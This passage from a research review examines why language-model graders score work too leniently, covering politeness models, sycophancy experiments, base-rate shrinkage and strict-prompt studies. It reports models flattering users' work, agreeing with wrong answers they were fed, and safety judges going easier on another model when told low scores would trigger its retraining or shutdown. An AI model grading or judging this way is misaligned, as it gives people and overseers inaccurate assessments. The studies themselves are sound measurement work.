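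Lee proposes, but has not shown, that a model trained on this literature will overestimate how often research succeeds and may be worse at recognising flawed work. Lee outlines one experiment in which models would estimate the chances of success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start, and another that would add records of failed trials to the prompt. Neither experiment would separate the effects of pretraining from those of preference training unless it included base models.

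The cited figures also measure results, not judgements of quality. A model could learn that most published experiments succeed and still give a careless paper a low grade. Published reviews are closer to grading, and outside ICLR they probably lean favourable too, because many venues release reviews only for accepted papers. Reference letters and staff appraisals may also be generous, but Lee gives no figures for them.

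Pretraining and preference training could also work together. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, earlier training sets the initial odds of a generous grade, and the rewards in preference training determine how much those odds change. If favourable text in the pretraining data were enough alone to cause leniency, base models should already be lenient. The base models that Sato and colleagues tested did not cluster around 8, which is evidence against that explanation, but only weak evidence if some of their scores were close to random.

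## Conflict avoidance when the author is absent

People often soften a verdict to avoid hurting or angering the person who hears it. Language models learn from text that such people wrote, so a model might grade gently for the same reason, even if no rater ever rewarded it for praise. Conflict avoidance explains leniency toward third-party work less easily, because the author isn't there. But the model may have mistaken the user for the author, or it may have learned in training to grade gently when the author might read the grade later. It could also be tactful out of habit in any evaluation, whoever reads it.

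### A model of polite speech

In 2020 the psychologist Erica Yoon and colleagues published a mathematical model of how people choose polite words. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted it to the choices of language models. A speaker has tasted a listener's cake, privately rates it from 1 to 5 stars, and must say something about it. The speaker weighs three things:

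utility of a remark = *ω*₁ × informing + *ω*₂ × kindness + *ω*₃ × appearance

Informing is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating from the remark. Kindness is the average rating that the listener will infer. Appearance is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the balance *φ* between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, where 1 is pure honesty and 0 is pure kindness. The weights *ω* add up to 1. The speaker picks each remark with a probability proportional to e^(*α* × utility), so when *α* is large, the speaker nearly always picks the remark with the highest utility.

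People who wanted to be both informative and kind tended to describe a one-star cake indirectly, for example as "not amazing". The invented numbers below show how the formula produces this indirectness. The weights are 0.3 for informing, 0.2 for kindness and 0.5 for appearance.

| Remark | Chance that the listener infers one star | Average rating inferred | Chance that the listener infers the intended balance | Utility |
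| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | 10% | −0.98 |
| "Not amazing" | 25% | 2.5 | 50% | −0.26 |
| "Good" | 2% | 4.0 | 20% | −1.18 |

For "not amazing", the sum is 0.3 × ln 0.25 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.416 + 0.500 − 0.347. With an *α* of 4, the speaker says it about 92% of the time. If the speaker didn't care about appearance and split the weight 0.6 to 0.4 between informing and kindness, "terrible" would have a higher utility than "not amazing", 0.35 against 0.17. So in this example, the speaker hedges because they care how they look.

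If the baker is a stranger and the listener is a user who wants an opinion on the cake, the user gains nothing from a high rating, so the kindness term should mostly disappear. The appearance term can remain, because a remark can still make the speaker look considerate to the user.

A number also leaves less room for tact than a phrase does. A grader can truthfully call a one-star cake "not amazing", but can give it a kinder score only by giving a wrong one. If politeness affects grading, it should therefore affect comments more readily than scores.

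### What the fitted weights showed

Murthy and colleagues presented models with 13 situations like the cake and asked them to choose among eight remarks, four adjectives and their negations. They tested versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash and OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025. With no instruction about goals, the models strongly favoured being informative, which a general habit of avoiding conflict would not produce.

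Versions that reasoned before answering leaned further that way, with *φ* higher by 0.23 at low reasoning effort and by 0.21 at medium. The weight on informing also rose significantly in the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but not in Google's. The reasoning versions were different models from the non-reasoning ones (o4-mini versus GPT-4o, for example), so other changes between the models may explain part of the difference.

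Instructions about goals had large effects on the models. When the prompt told them to be informative instead of making someone feel good, *φ* and the weight on informing rose. When it told them the opposite, *φ* fell sharply, the weight on informing fell and the weight on appearance rose. People's *φ* changed much less: it was 0.49 when they tried to be informative and 0.37 when they tried to be kind. Some reasoning made the models respond more strongly to the feel-good instruction, so reasoning can reinforce a request for kindness as well as make a model blunter.

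The experiment by Murthy and colleagues doesn't test whether a model is lenient when the author is absent. In the third-person version of the task, the model predicts what a named speaker would say to a named listener. Murthy and colleagues describe this as simulating a model that acts as a judge, but the baker in the story is present and asks for the verdict, and the model predicts someone else's remark instead of giving its own. They also average the weights they report over this version and two others, in which the speaker is the user or the model, so the weights don't show whether the third-person framing made the remarks blunter. Every version states the true rating, so the experiment measures how a model words a judgement, not whether the judgement is lenient.

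Murthy and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on two preference datasets with two training methods. The choice of starting model affected the weights more than the dataset or the method did. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, and training on the same data did not make the two converge. But UltraFeedback, a dataset designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on informing more than HH-RLHF, which puts more emphasis on avoiding harm.

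Both starting models were chat versions that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The differences between them could come from that training as easily as from pretraining, so this result does not show that tact comes mainly from pretraining.

### Whose work and whose opinion

The best-known test of whether authorship affects a model's feedback is now mostly of historical interest. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chat models (two early versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. Some prompts added that the user had written the text or really liked it, and others that the user had not written it or really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive than those on the same text without the added sentence.

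The comments were more often positive when the user claimed to have written or liked the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues treated "I did not write" as another hint of dislike, although a user who says it may have no opinion of the text. Their measure counts how often the tone changed, not by how much, and involves no grades. It also can't show whether the comments on unattributed text, the closest case to third-party work, were already too generous.

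One of their examples shows that harsher comments can be less accurate. The text argued, essentially correctly, that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. Claude 2 called the argument strong when the user liked it, but when the user disliked it, Claude 2 called its premise flawed and denied that sunlight is a true mix of all visible wavelengths.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on personal decisions, such as the choice of a cat's name, rather than on grading. In most model families, older versions agreed more when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked a neutral question, while newer versions agreed less. But newer models still respond to a stated preference. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of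 the 106 models.

Other studies changed the grammatical person of an opinion. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same claims about hobbies, relationships and health in different forms. Claims that began "I believe" drew more sycophancy than claims that began "the user believes". Both phrasings attribute the claim to the user, so this comparison doesn't test whether models treat a user's claims differently from a stranger's.

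The institute also found that questions drew almost no sycophancy, 24 percentage points less than statements of the same claims. A request to grade an unattributed paper is normally a question or an instruction with no opinion attached, so it resembles the questions. However, the sycophancy scores came from two model graders and depended more on which grader was used than on which model was tested.

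*When Truth Is Overridden*, published in August 2025, tested a situation closer to that of an absent stranger. Seven small open models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a wrong answer, which the prompt attributed either to the user ("I believe") or to another person ("they believe"). On average, the models agreed with the wrong answer 13.6% more when it was attributed to the user. The person's claimed level of expertise made almost no difference. The paper suggests that the third person weakens the pressure to agree by creating psychological distance, as it can for human readers.

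Distance does not always have this effect. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on more than 42,000 factual questions, using 21 ways of presenting an opinion. Introducing a wrong answer with "we think" lowered accuracy the most, by 29 points. Attributing it to an unnamed outside expert caused the second-largest drop, 16 points, which was more than the user's own "I think" caused. The two studies used different models and question formats, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

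The result for outside experts also suggests a source of leniency other than tact. A research paper consists largely of confident claims by absent experts, and a model that gives such claims too much credit will miss or excuse errors and grade the paper too high. This is only a possibility, because Seo and colleagues tested short factual answers, not papers.

### The advice to hide authorship

A common tip for getting honest criticism relies on the same contrast. In *When you should lie to the language model*, a blog post from when GPT-4o was current, Goedecke advises users to present their own work as someone else's. In his prompt for a draft blog post, he tells the model that he is reviewing the post for another person and that the model may be "as critical as needed". He writes that models used to open with praise before criticizing, but that with this prompt the whole answer became detailed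 criticism. Just asking for critical feedback had not worked well for him.

Goedecke also argues that a model will treat the user as the author of any text in the prompt unless the user clearly denies it. If he is right, some apparent leniency towards strangers' work is ordinary sycophancy towards the user. This would matter most when a teacher or editor pastes in a text and just asks for a grade. It explains the peer-review experiments poorly, because the conference guidelines in the prompt make it fairly clear that the user is not the author. Anyone grading third-party work can rule out this cause by truthfully stating that someone else wrote the text.

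His evidence is his experience with his own posts. The prompt also both denies authorship and gives permission to be critical, so either change could have produced the blunter answers. More importantly, he did not compare the criticism with anyone else's judgement of the posts. A model that drops its opening praise may still miss the main flaw or invent faults to satisfy the request.

Attempts to suppress flattery can overshoot. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates, using prompts that presupposed a position. An instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama agree with the user more, but made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree.

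A user who has already revealed the author cannot reliably undo it by asking the model to forget. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with race and gender in 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt omitted those details. For GPT-4.1, the average gap in log-odds was 3.85. When they asked the model to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender, the gap grew to 9.24. They got better results by letting the model consult a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the details. For grading, the equivalent is a new conversation that leaves out the author's name and any relationship to the user.

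### Soft wording and soft scores

The politeness model predicts gentle wording more directly than high grades, and earlier evidence shows that one can occur without the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite often praised failing exam answers although its average score was almost unbiased, while GPT-5 wrote restrained reviews of conference papers but scored them too high. The models in Sunkavalli's study also differed widely in how severely they graded the same essays, and a polite manner shared by all of them could not explain that difference.

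Still, a review's wording and score are related. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) compared model-written reviews before and after the model received guidance on scoring. When the guidance corrected an overly high score, the review contained less praise for novelty and slightly more criticism of methods. When the score stayed too high, praise for novelty remained or increased slightly. The changes were small, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model first changed its view of the paper or adjusted the text to match a different score.

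Removing the praise could help a student who relies on the comments, but an admissions office would still receive marks that are too high.

### Consequences for an absent party

A more direct test is to tell a model that its verdict will affect whoever produced the work. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three open-weight models label 1,520 answers from another language model as safe or unsafe. The prompt either mentioned no consequences or stated one of three: low scores would lead to the answering model being retrained, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

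All three consequences lowered the share of answers that the judges called unsafe. Gupta, Nair and colleagues report an average drop of about 3 percentage points and a maximum of 9.8 points, for one judge on borderline answers. Their detailed results for the two safety collections show a smaller average drop of about 1.6 points. Across the 72 combinations of judge, answer type and consequence in those collections, verdicts became more lenient in 46, became more severe in 16 and stayed the same in 10.

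They suggest that training has made the judges inclined to avoid conflict. The results only partly fit this explanation. If the judges were sparing the other model, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect, but it had no more effect than the threat of retraining. The prospect of wide release should have made a careful judge stricter, but it made the judges more lenient on average. A simpler possible explanation is that any added sentence about important context shifts the verdicts a little. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no condition with an added sentence of similar length and tone that mentioned no consequences.

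A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the only judge whose reasoning was examined. A model can react to wording without reasoning about it, so the omission does not reveal a hidden motive. The result may not extend to human authors. In an experiment described in the next section, a model's ratings did not change when a worker's bonus was at stake.

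### What is left to explain

Conflict avoidance would lead models to raise scores for weak work, where an honest grade would hurt, but it gives them no reason to lower scores for strong work. Yet several models score the best conference papers and essays below the human reference, and this compression of scores appears even where a model is severe on average. Conflict avoidance also doesn't fit GPT-4o's many rejections when the model decided from other people's reviews.

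Conflict avoidance explains polite comments on failing work better than it explains lenient scores, though it may raise the scores of weak papers somewhat, particularly when the prompt doesn't say who the author is. These studies offer little evidence that it has a large effect on scores when the prompt identifies the author as a stranger. The only experiment here that varied the consequences for an absent party found shifts of a few points, and more severe threats did not produce larger shifts.

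A better test would keep the work and the rubric the same and change one sentence in the prompt. That sentence could say that the user wrote the work, that a stranger wrote it and will read the review, or that a stranger wrote it and will never see the review. A fourth version of the prompt would not mention the author. Human reference scores would show which grades were accurate, and separate ratings of the comments would show changes in tone. If models raise grades to spare authors' feelings, a stranger's weak work should score higher when the stranger will read the review than when only the user will. If the scores are equally high in both cases, something else must explain the leniency, perhaps a general tendency to grade generously or the way the model uses the scale.

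## Base rates and the use of the scale

When a grader can't tell how good a piece of work is, it has to rely on what such work is usually like. If it overestimates how good such work usually is, its grades will be too high, even without any wish to please the user or spare the author.

### Combining an impression with the pool average

Suppose that a grader's impression of each piece of work equals its true quality plus a random error. The best estimate of the quality is then

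estimate = pool mean + reliability × (impression − pool mean)

The reliability is the share of the variance in impressions that comes from real differences in quality:

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Reliability is 1 when impressions contain no error and 0 when they are pure noise. "Best" means that no other straight-line rule has a smaller average squared error. Statisticians call the pull towards the mean shrinkage. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026), a paper on trials run at several sites, likewise equates the weight on a site's own result with the reliability of that result.

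If a reviewer's impression of a paper is 3 out of 10, the pool's mean is 5.1, and the reliability is 0.3, the reviewer should give the paper 5.1 + 0.3 × (3 − 5.1) = 4.47. A reviewer who wrongly assumes a mean of 6.5 will give it 6.5 + 0.3 × (3 − 6.5) = 5.45.

| Impression | Grade with the true mean (5.1) | Grade with an assumed mean of 6.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.47 | 5.45 |
| 5.1 | 5.10 | 6.08 |
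| 8 | 5.97 | 6.95 |

Caution alone raises the weak paper's grade by 1.47 points. It also lowers the grades of strong papers, so the reviewer's grades still average 5.1 if the reviewer assumes the true mean. Assuming the wrong mean raises every grade by 0.98 points, which makes the reviewer lenient on average.

The 4.47 is correct on average for papers that give this reviewer an impression of 3, because their average quality is 4.47. But papers that truly deserve a 3 also get 4.47 on average, so a study that sorts papers by their true quality will find even a perfectly rational reviewer too generous to the weak ones.

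In the straight line from the first section, *b* is the reliability, and the line meets the reference scores at the mean the grader assumed. For GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers, they met at about 10. If a wrong base rate were the only cause of its leniency, GPT-5 would have had to assume that the average submission deserved full marks, so something else probably contributed. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, which fits the formula better, with a low reliability and an assumed mean of about 6.5.

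The assumed mean matters less when the evidence is good. At a reliability of 0.8, the weak paper would get 3.42 with the true mean and 3.70 with the wrong one. A grader who ignored the pool would give it a 3. Overestimating base rates therefore makes a grader lenient towards weak work, but neglecting them doesn't.

### Realistic values for papers

A reliability of 0.3 is realistic for a single review. If two reviewers make independent errors of similar size, the correlation between their readings of the same papers equals the reliability of one reading. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a statistical model to ICLR's first-round ratings and estimated this correlation at 0.27 for the 2023 conference and 0.19 for 2027.

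Discussion makes reviewers agree more. In the recorded ratings for 2025, the correlation between reviewers' scores rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and the discussion to 0.33 afterwards. But reviewers who have read one another's comments no longer make independent errors. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the score changes without adding new information about the papers, agreement rose and the selection of papers got worse.

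The reliability of ratings depends on the pool of papers as well as on the reviewer. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023, but the papers had become harder to tell apart because fewer received clearly high ratings. All these figures describe human reviewers, and a model's reliability could be higher or lower.

Several independent readings are more reliable than one. Three readings with a reliability of 0.3 each have a combined reliability of 0.56. If those readings averaged 3, the weak paper's grade would fall from 4.47 to 3.92. Three runs of the same model would help less, because they would share many errors.

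The right mean also depends on which pool of papers the paper is compared with. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reports that acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% to 46.0% by topic. The mean reviewer score was 4.49 in the 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates and 5.11 in the 20 with the highest. If the weak paper belonged to the low-acceptance group, its grade would be 4.04.

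### Chief executives

Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested how a model's use of the scale changes with the evidence and with what the prompt says about the pool. They had GPT-5-mini rate chief executives, job applications and online workers, using two versions of a scale from 1 to 5. One had labels from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", with "Meets Expectations" in the middle. In the other, each rating stood for a fifth of the pool, from 1 for the bottom 20% to 5 for the top 20%.

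The executives headed the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The prompt asked how each had performed in 2024 but gave only a name and company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. With the labels, about 60% of the executives got the middle rating and almost none got the lowest.

With the scale of fifths, GPT-5-mini put one executive (0.2%) in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next. A correct division into fifths would average 3, but the model's ratings averaged 3.57. They had averaged 3.41 with the labels, so telling the model the distribution raised its ratings.

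Caution would make bottom ratings somewhat rarer. If quality and error follow normal distributions and the reliability is 0.3, a grader who rates each executive by the best estimate of their quality will put about 6% in the bottom fifth and 26% in the next. But the same grader will also put about 6% in the top fifth and 26% in the fifth below it, so the average rating will stay at 3. Even a grader cautious enough to put only 0.2% in the bottom fifth would put about 19% in the next, far more than the model's 3.4%.

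If the model overestimates the average executive, that would explain the rest. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that it learned to do so from human writing, which tends to describe leaders favorably, but they did not test this. The study shows that the model gave too few low ratings, but it can't show who should have received them because it has no reference scores for individual executives.

Rating three or five executives in one prompt spread the ratings out but did not lower them. In groups of five, the model put 0.8% of the executives in the bottom fifth. The average rose because the model used the top two ratings more often.

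### Job applications

Rilke and Sliwka needed work of known quality for the second study, so they had GPT-5-mini write applications of up to 200 words for three entry-level jobs, such as junior business analyst. They randomly assigned each application a target fifth of the quality range. A separate instance of the model, which was not given the intended levels, then rated the applications.

When the model rated applications one at a time with the labels, it mostly gave those from the bottom fifth a 2 or a 3, and those from the next fifth a 3 or a 4. It rated strong applications more accurately. The table compares average ratings in the two studies. Its figures for applications come from Rilke and Sliwka's regression and are for an application of middle quality.

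| Work | Scale | One at a time | Three together | Five together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executives | Labels | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Executives | Fifths | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Applications | Labels | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Applications | Fifths | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |

Rating in groups made the model less lenient towards applications but more lenient towards executives. When the prompt contained five applications and used the scale of fifths, the model put roughly 20% of applications in each category. Telling the model the distribution made almost no difference when it saw one application at a time (3.68 against 3.71). It helped much more when the model could see other applications, perhaps because they showed it what the pool was like.

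Comparison with other applications made individual ratings more accurate. When five applications were rated together rather than on their own, the average gap between rating and intended level fell from 0.75 points to about 0.51 with the labels, and from 0.68 to about 0.53 with the fifths. The stated distribution mainly changed how high the ratings were overall, and the better average did not make individual ratings more accurate.

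Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever fault is stronger. When the model gives mostly middle ratings, as with executives, comparison leads it to use more of the scale, mainly the high end. Comparison also helps an already lenient model identify which applications are worse than others. This explanation fits both results, but two kinds of work are too few to establish a rule.

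The intended level is also a weak substitute for a human score. A model asked for a bottom-fifth application may write one that is better than the bottom fifth of real applications, and a rating of 2 might then be fair. The prompt template in the paper's appendix also mistakenly describes the second-best level as the "second-worst quality tier", which may have led the model to write some of those applications worse than intended.

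### Transcription workers

The evidence in the third study was a count of correct answers, taken from an earlier experiment with human raters. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) ran that experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and reported it in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*. Workers typed out the text in hard-to-read images, ten on each of ten pages. A rater saw how many images a worker had got right on one random page and judged the worker's performance on all ten pages. The rater also learned that the 780 workers had averaged 42.5% correct, with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points.

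Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini each worker's page result and the pool's mean and spread. When the model rated with the labels, it still gave 56.5% of the workers the middle rating. The prompt showed how a worker compared with the others, but not how far above average a worker had to be to exceed expectations. When the model used the scale of fifths, both the leniency and the crowding in the middle disappeared, even though it rated each worker in a separate prompt.

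Rilke and Sliwka then asked for a rating from 0 to 100 that should reflect the worker's percentage over all ten pages. A straight line describes the model's answers almost perfectly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

This is the pool-mean formula with a mean of 42.5 and a reliability of 0.525, because the constant term is (1 − 0.525) × 42.5 = 20.2. A worker who gets three images out of ten correct receives a 36, about halfway between the observed 30% and the pool mean.

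The prompt did not state a reliability, but the model's implicit value was close to the right one. The variance of performance among workers is 15.5², or about 240 squared percentage points. If a worker gets each image right with probability *p*, the share correct on a ten-image page has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/10. This averages about 220 squared percentage points across these workers. The reliability is then roughly 240 / (240 + 220) = 0.52. This ignores differences in difficulty between pages, which had different time limits.

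People were close to the formula on average too. Without a bonus at stake, their mean rating was 43.2, and the workers' true mean was 42.6. But individual raters gave very different ratings on the same evidence. The page result explained 27% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 99% of the variance in the model's. The model's ratings were also about 9 points closer to the workers' true performance than people's ratings were.

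### Pay that depends on the rating

People may also rate generously because they care about the person they are rating. Kusterer and Sliwka add this motive to the formula as a separate term:

rating = pool-mean estimate + concern × worker's gain per rating point / weight on accuracy

Concern is how much the rater values the worker's welfare, and the gain includes both money and the pleasure of a high rating. The new term raises every rating by the same amount, whatever the evidence. An inflated pool mean has the same effect, so either could explain ratings that are uniformly too high. To tell them apart, an experiment has to change what the worker stands to gain while keeping the evidence and the pool information the same.

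Kusterer and Sliwka told some raters that the worker would receive $1 plus $2 × rating / 100. On the same evidence, these raters gave 9.7 points more than raters whose decision had no effect on pay. The extra points were worth about 19 cents to a worker they would never meet. When Rilke and Sliwka added the same information to GPT-5-mini's prompt, its ratings changed by −0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

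If concern for the worker had been raising GPT-5-mini's ratings, the bonus should have raised them further, as it did for the human raters, but it did not. The model's ratings were not lenient without the bonus either, so there is no sign of concern that the bonus left unchanged. Concern for the worker therefore does not seem to affect how the model rates in this setting.

However, concern could have little effect on the model's answer in this setting, because the prompt defined the right answer as a percentage and supplied nearly everything needed to calculate it. An essay or a research paper leaves more to the grader's judgement. Rilke and Sliwka also did not test a bonus or similar consequence with executives or applications, where the model was lenient and the test would have been more informative.

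Kusterer and Sliwka measured human raters' concern for others by having them divide money between themselves and a worker. They expected the more generous raters to be more lenient when pay depended on the rating, but found no evidence of this. Those raters spent more time on the task and rated more accurately. Paying raters for accuracy reduced leniency, lowering the mean rating from 51.5 to 46.7 when the rating determined the worker's pay.

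### Stating a base rate and applying it

GPT-5-mini used the distribution correctly for transcription workers but not for executives, although both prompts stated it. The distribution defines a 1 as the bottom fifth of the pool but doesn't show what level of performance that corresponds to. The workers' prompt also gave the mean and standard deviation of their results, from which the cutoff can be estimated. If performance is roughly normal, the bottom fifth ends at about 42.5 − 0.84 × 15.5, or 29.5% correct. For executives, the model had to rely on its own idea of average performance, and the stated distribution could not correct that idea if it was wrong.

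The model's judgments of famous people may also be harder to change than its judgments of anonymous workers. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested model judges that label text as safe or unsafe. The judges mostly kept their verdicts when the prompt supplied new context, but changed them more often on samples whose words were rarer in a large collection of web text. Executives of large companies appear often in web text, but this is only a parallel, since the safety judges were not grading anyone's performance.

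A model can repeat a base rate accurately while its separate answers depart from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave the correct 70% and 30%. Grading differs from this task because the works differ, so a good grader can match a distribution without choosing anything at random.

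Examples may convey a base rate better than a stated figure. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told small open models how often a coin landed on heads and measured the probability they gave to heads. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the prompt said, and chat models did only somewhat better. When the prompt contained a series of past flips, as few as three brought the models noticeably closer to the true odds, though even 100 did not remove the error. Most of the error came from the models' starting assumptions, while their response to new evidence was broadly sound.

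Models can also give the evidence the wrong weight. *BayesBench* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the correct estimate after *t* coin flips is (1 + heads) / (2 + *t*). This is the pool-mean formula with a mean of one half and a reliability of *t* / (*t* + 2). Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones often became too confident. A grader that is too confident in its impressions will compress the scale less, and a wrong pool mean will affect its grades less.

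*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a stated base rate for research papers. With a plain review form, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7,083 ICLR submissions an average of 1.46 points higher than human reviewers did. A prompt with past score patterns cut this gap to 0.05 points. But the prompt also included an instruction to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about a point, which could account for most of the change. The model's rank correlation with the human scores fell from 0.38 to 0.32.

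Another of their prompts left out the past scores and asked the model to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided. It reduced the gap to 0.20 points and left the rank correlation at 0.39, so instructions alone made the model much less lenient. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, models were still lenient when their prompt included statistics from an earlier conference.

None of these experiments changed only the stated mean. The formula predicts that, at a reliability of 0.3, a model that applies the stated mean should raise its grades by 0.7 points for every point the prompt adds to that mean. The increase should be smaller for work that is easier to judge.

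### Models that assume too little

Rilke and Sliwka tested only GPT-5-mini, and the study in which it performed best reduced each worker to a single number. Other models may assume a different average, which can be too low as well as too high. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared 33 configurations of model judges with workers' own ratings on a nine-point scale. On average, 29 of the configurations gave lower ratings than the workers did. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most severe, rating 3.23 points lower. If favourable text in pretraining led every model to overestimate the average, most of these judges should have been lenient, unless something else outweighed that effect.

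How a judge uses the scale matters even when its average score is nearly right. In that comparison, the scores from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.12 points above the workers', the smallest gap of any judge. But its scores bunched near the threshold for acceptance, and it accepted 78.4% of the responses, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

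## Prompts and grading formats that change severity

Someone who finds a grading model too lenient can reword the prompt, change the scale, supply a reference answer, compute the grade differently or switch to another model. Any of these can change the average score, the spread of scores or the ranking of the work. Rewording usually changes the average much more than the ranking.

### Strict instructions

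An instruction such as "be brutal" mostly lowers *a* in the straight line from the first section and leaves *b* unchanged. The invented compressed critic from that section gives a 6.0 to a paper that deserves a 3 and a 6.8 to one that deserves a 7. If the instruction takes two points off every score, the papers get 4.0 and 4.8. The weak paper's score is then one point too high, and the strong paper's is 2.2 points too low. The gap between the scores is still 0.8 instead of 4, and the critic has no new information about either paper.

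In experiments, prompts about severity have mostly changed the level of scores more than the ranking. In *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry* (2026), which shares only its main title with the study by Jain and colleagues, six models given the role of a strict judge scored Korean essays 0.75 points lower and summaries 0.61 points lower, without significantly changing either ranking. A lenient role changed the averages by only +0.09 and −0.06. Qin and colleagues' instruction to be selective with conference papers also changed the level far more than the ranking.

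Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured a larger drop. Their models scored answers to questions from nine benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 10, and strict scoring lowered the average from about 8.5 to about 5.5. They did not compare these averages with human scores, so 5.5 may be too severe.

Remarks that had nothing to do with quality still changed the strict judges' scores. When Xu and colleagues added a note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, Llama 3.1 8B scored it 1.56 points lower on average. A note that someone had carefully revised the answer raised the score by about 0.8 points. Anyone who wants an independent score should therefore remove such remarks, including other reviewers' opinions, before asking for one.

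Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested strict instructions on student code from two exams, one in computer vision (570 students) and one in machine learning (1,038 students). Two people had marked every submission. The default prompt described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The harsh prompt described it as a harsh teaching assistant, required the lowest defensible score for faulty or incomplete work, and ruled out partial credit for code that did not run correctly. The table gives each model's average error in points, measured against the mean of the two human marks.

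| Model | Vision exam (35 points), default | Vision exam, harsh | Machine-learning exam (about 65 points), default | Machine-learning exam, harsh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 | 4.30 | 5.11 |

The harsh prompt made all four less accurate wherever Habibullah and colleagues tried it. For scale, the two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 points on the vision exam and 5.13 on the other.

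Open-weight models fared much worse. On the vision exam, 14 of 17 had an average error of at least 8 points with the harsh prompt, and three of them gave nearly every student a zero. The errors came from the prompt's rules rather than the word "harsh". When Habibullah and colleagues called the assistant fair but kept the rules, Mistral Small still gave almost no marks. When they called it harsh but left out the rules, the error of the three models they tested changed by less than two points. In two sets of results that they checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a zero had feedback listing partial credit that was left out of the grade.

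On the machine-learning exam, 15 of the 17 open models marked too high with the default prompt. The harsh prompt made seven of them more accurate, and the most lenient models tended to improve the most. For GPT-5.4, the right instruction depended on the exam. It had been marking the vision exam too low, so a lenient prompt cut its error there from 4.69 points to 2.69, but a lenient prompt raised its error on the machine-learning exam from 4.30 to 8.30.

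### Tone and detail

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, use a simple formula to predict whether such a shift will help:

change in misalignment = |leniency + shift| − |leniency|

A negative result means the critic's average has moved closer to the human one. For a lenient critic, this happens when the prompt lowers the average by less than twice the original leniency. If a critic is 0.3 points lenient and an instruction lowers its average by 0.75, the critic ends up 0.45 points severe, which is further from the human average than before. If a critic is already severe, any further drop makes its average less accurate.

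One experiment varied the politeness of the prompt while keeping the scoring criteria identical. Eight models scored the relevance of 3,498 passages to search queries on a scale from 0 to 3. The prompts ranged from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to effusively grateful.

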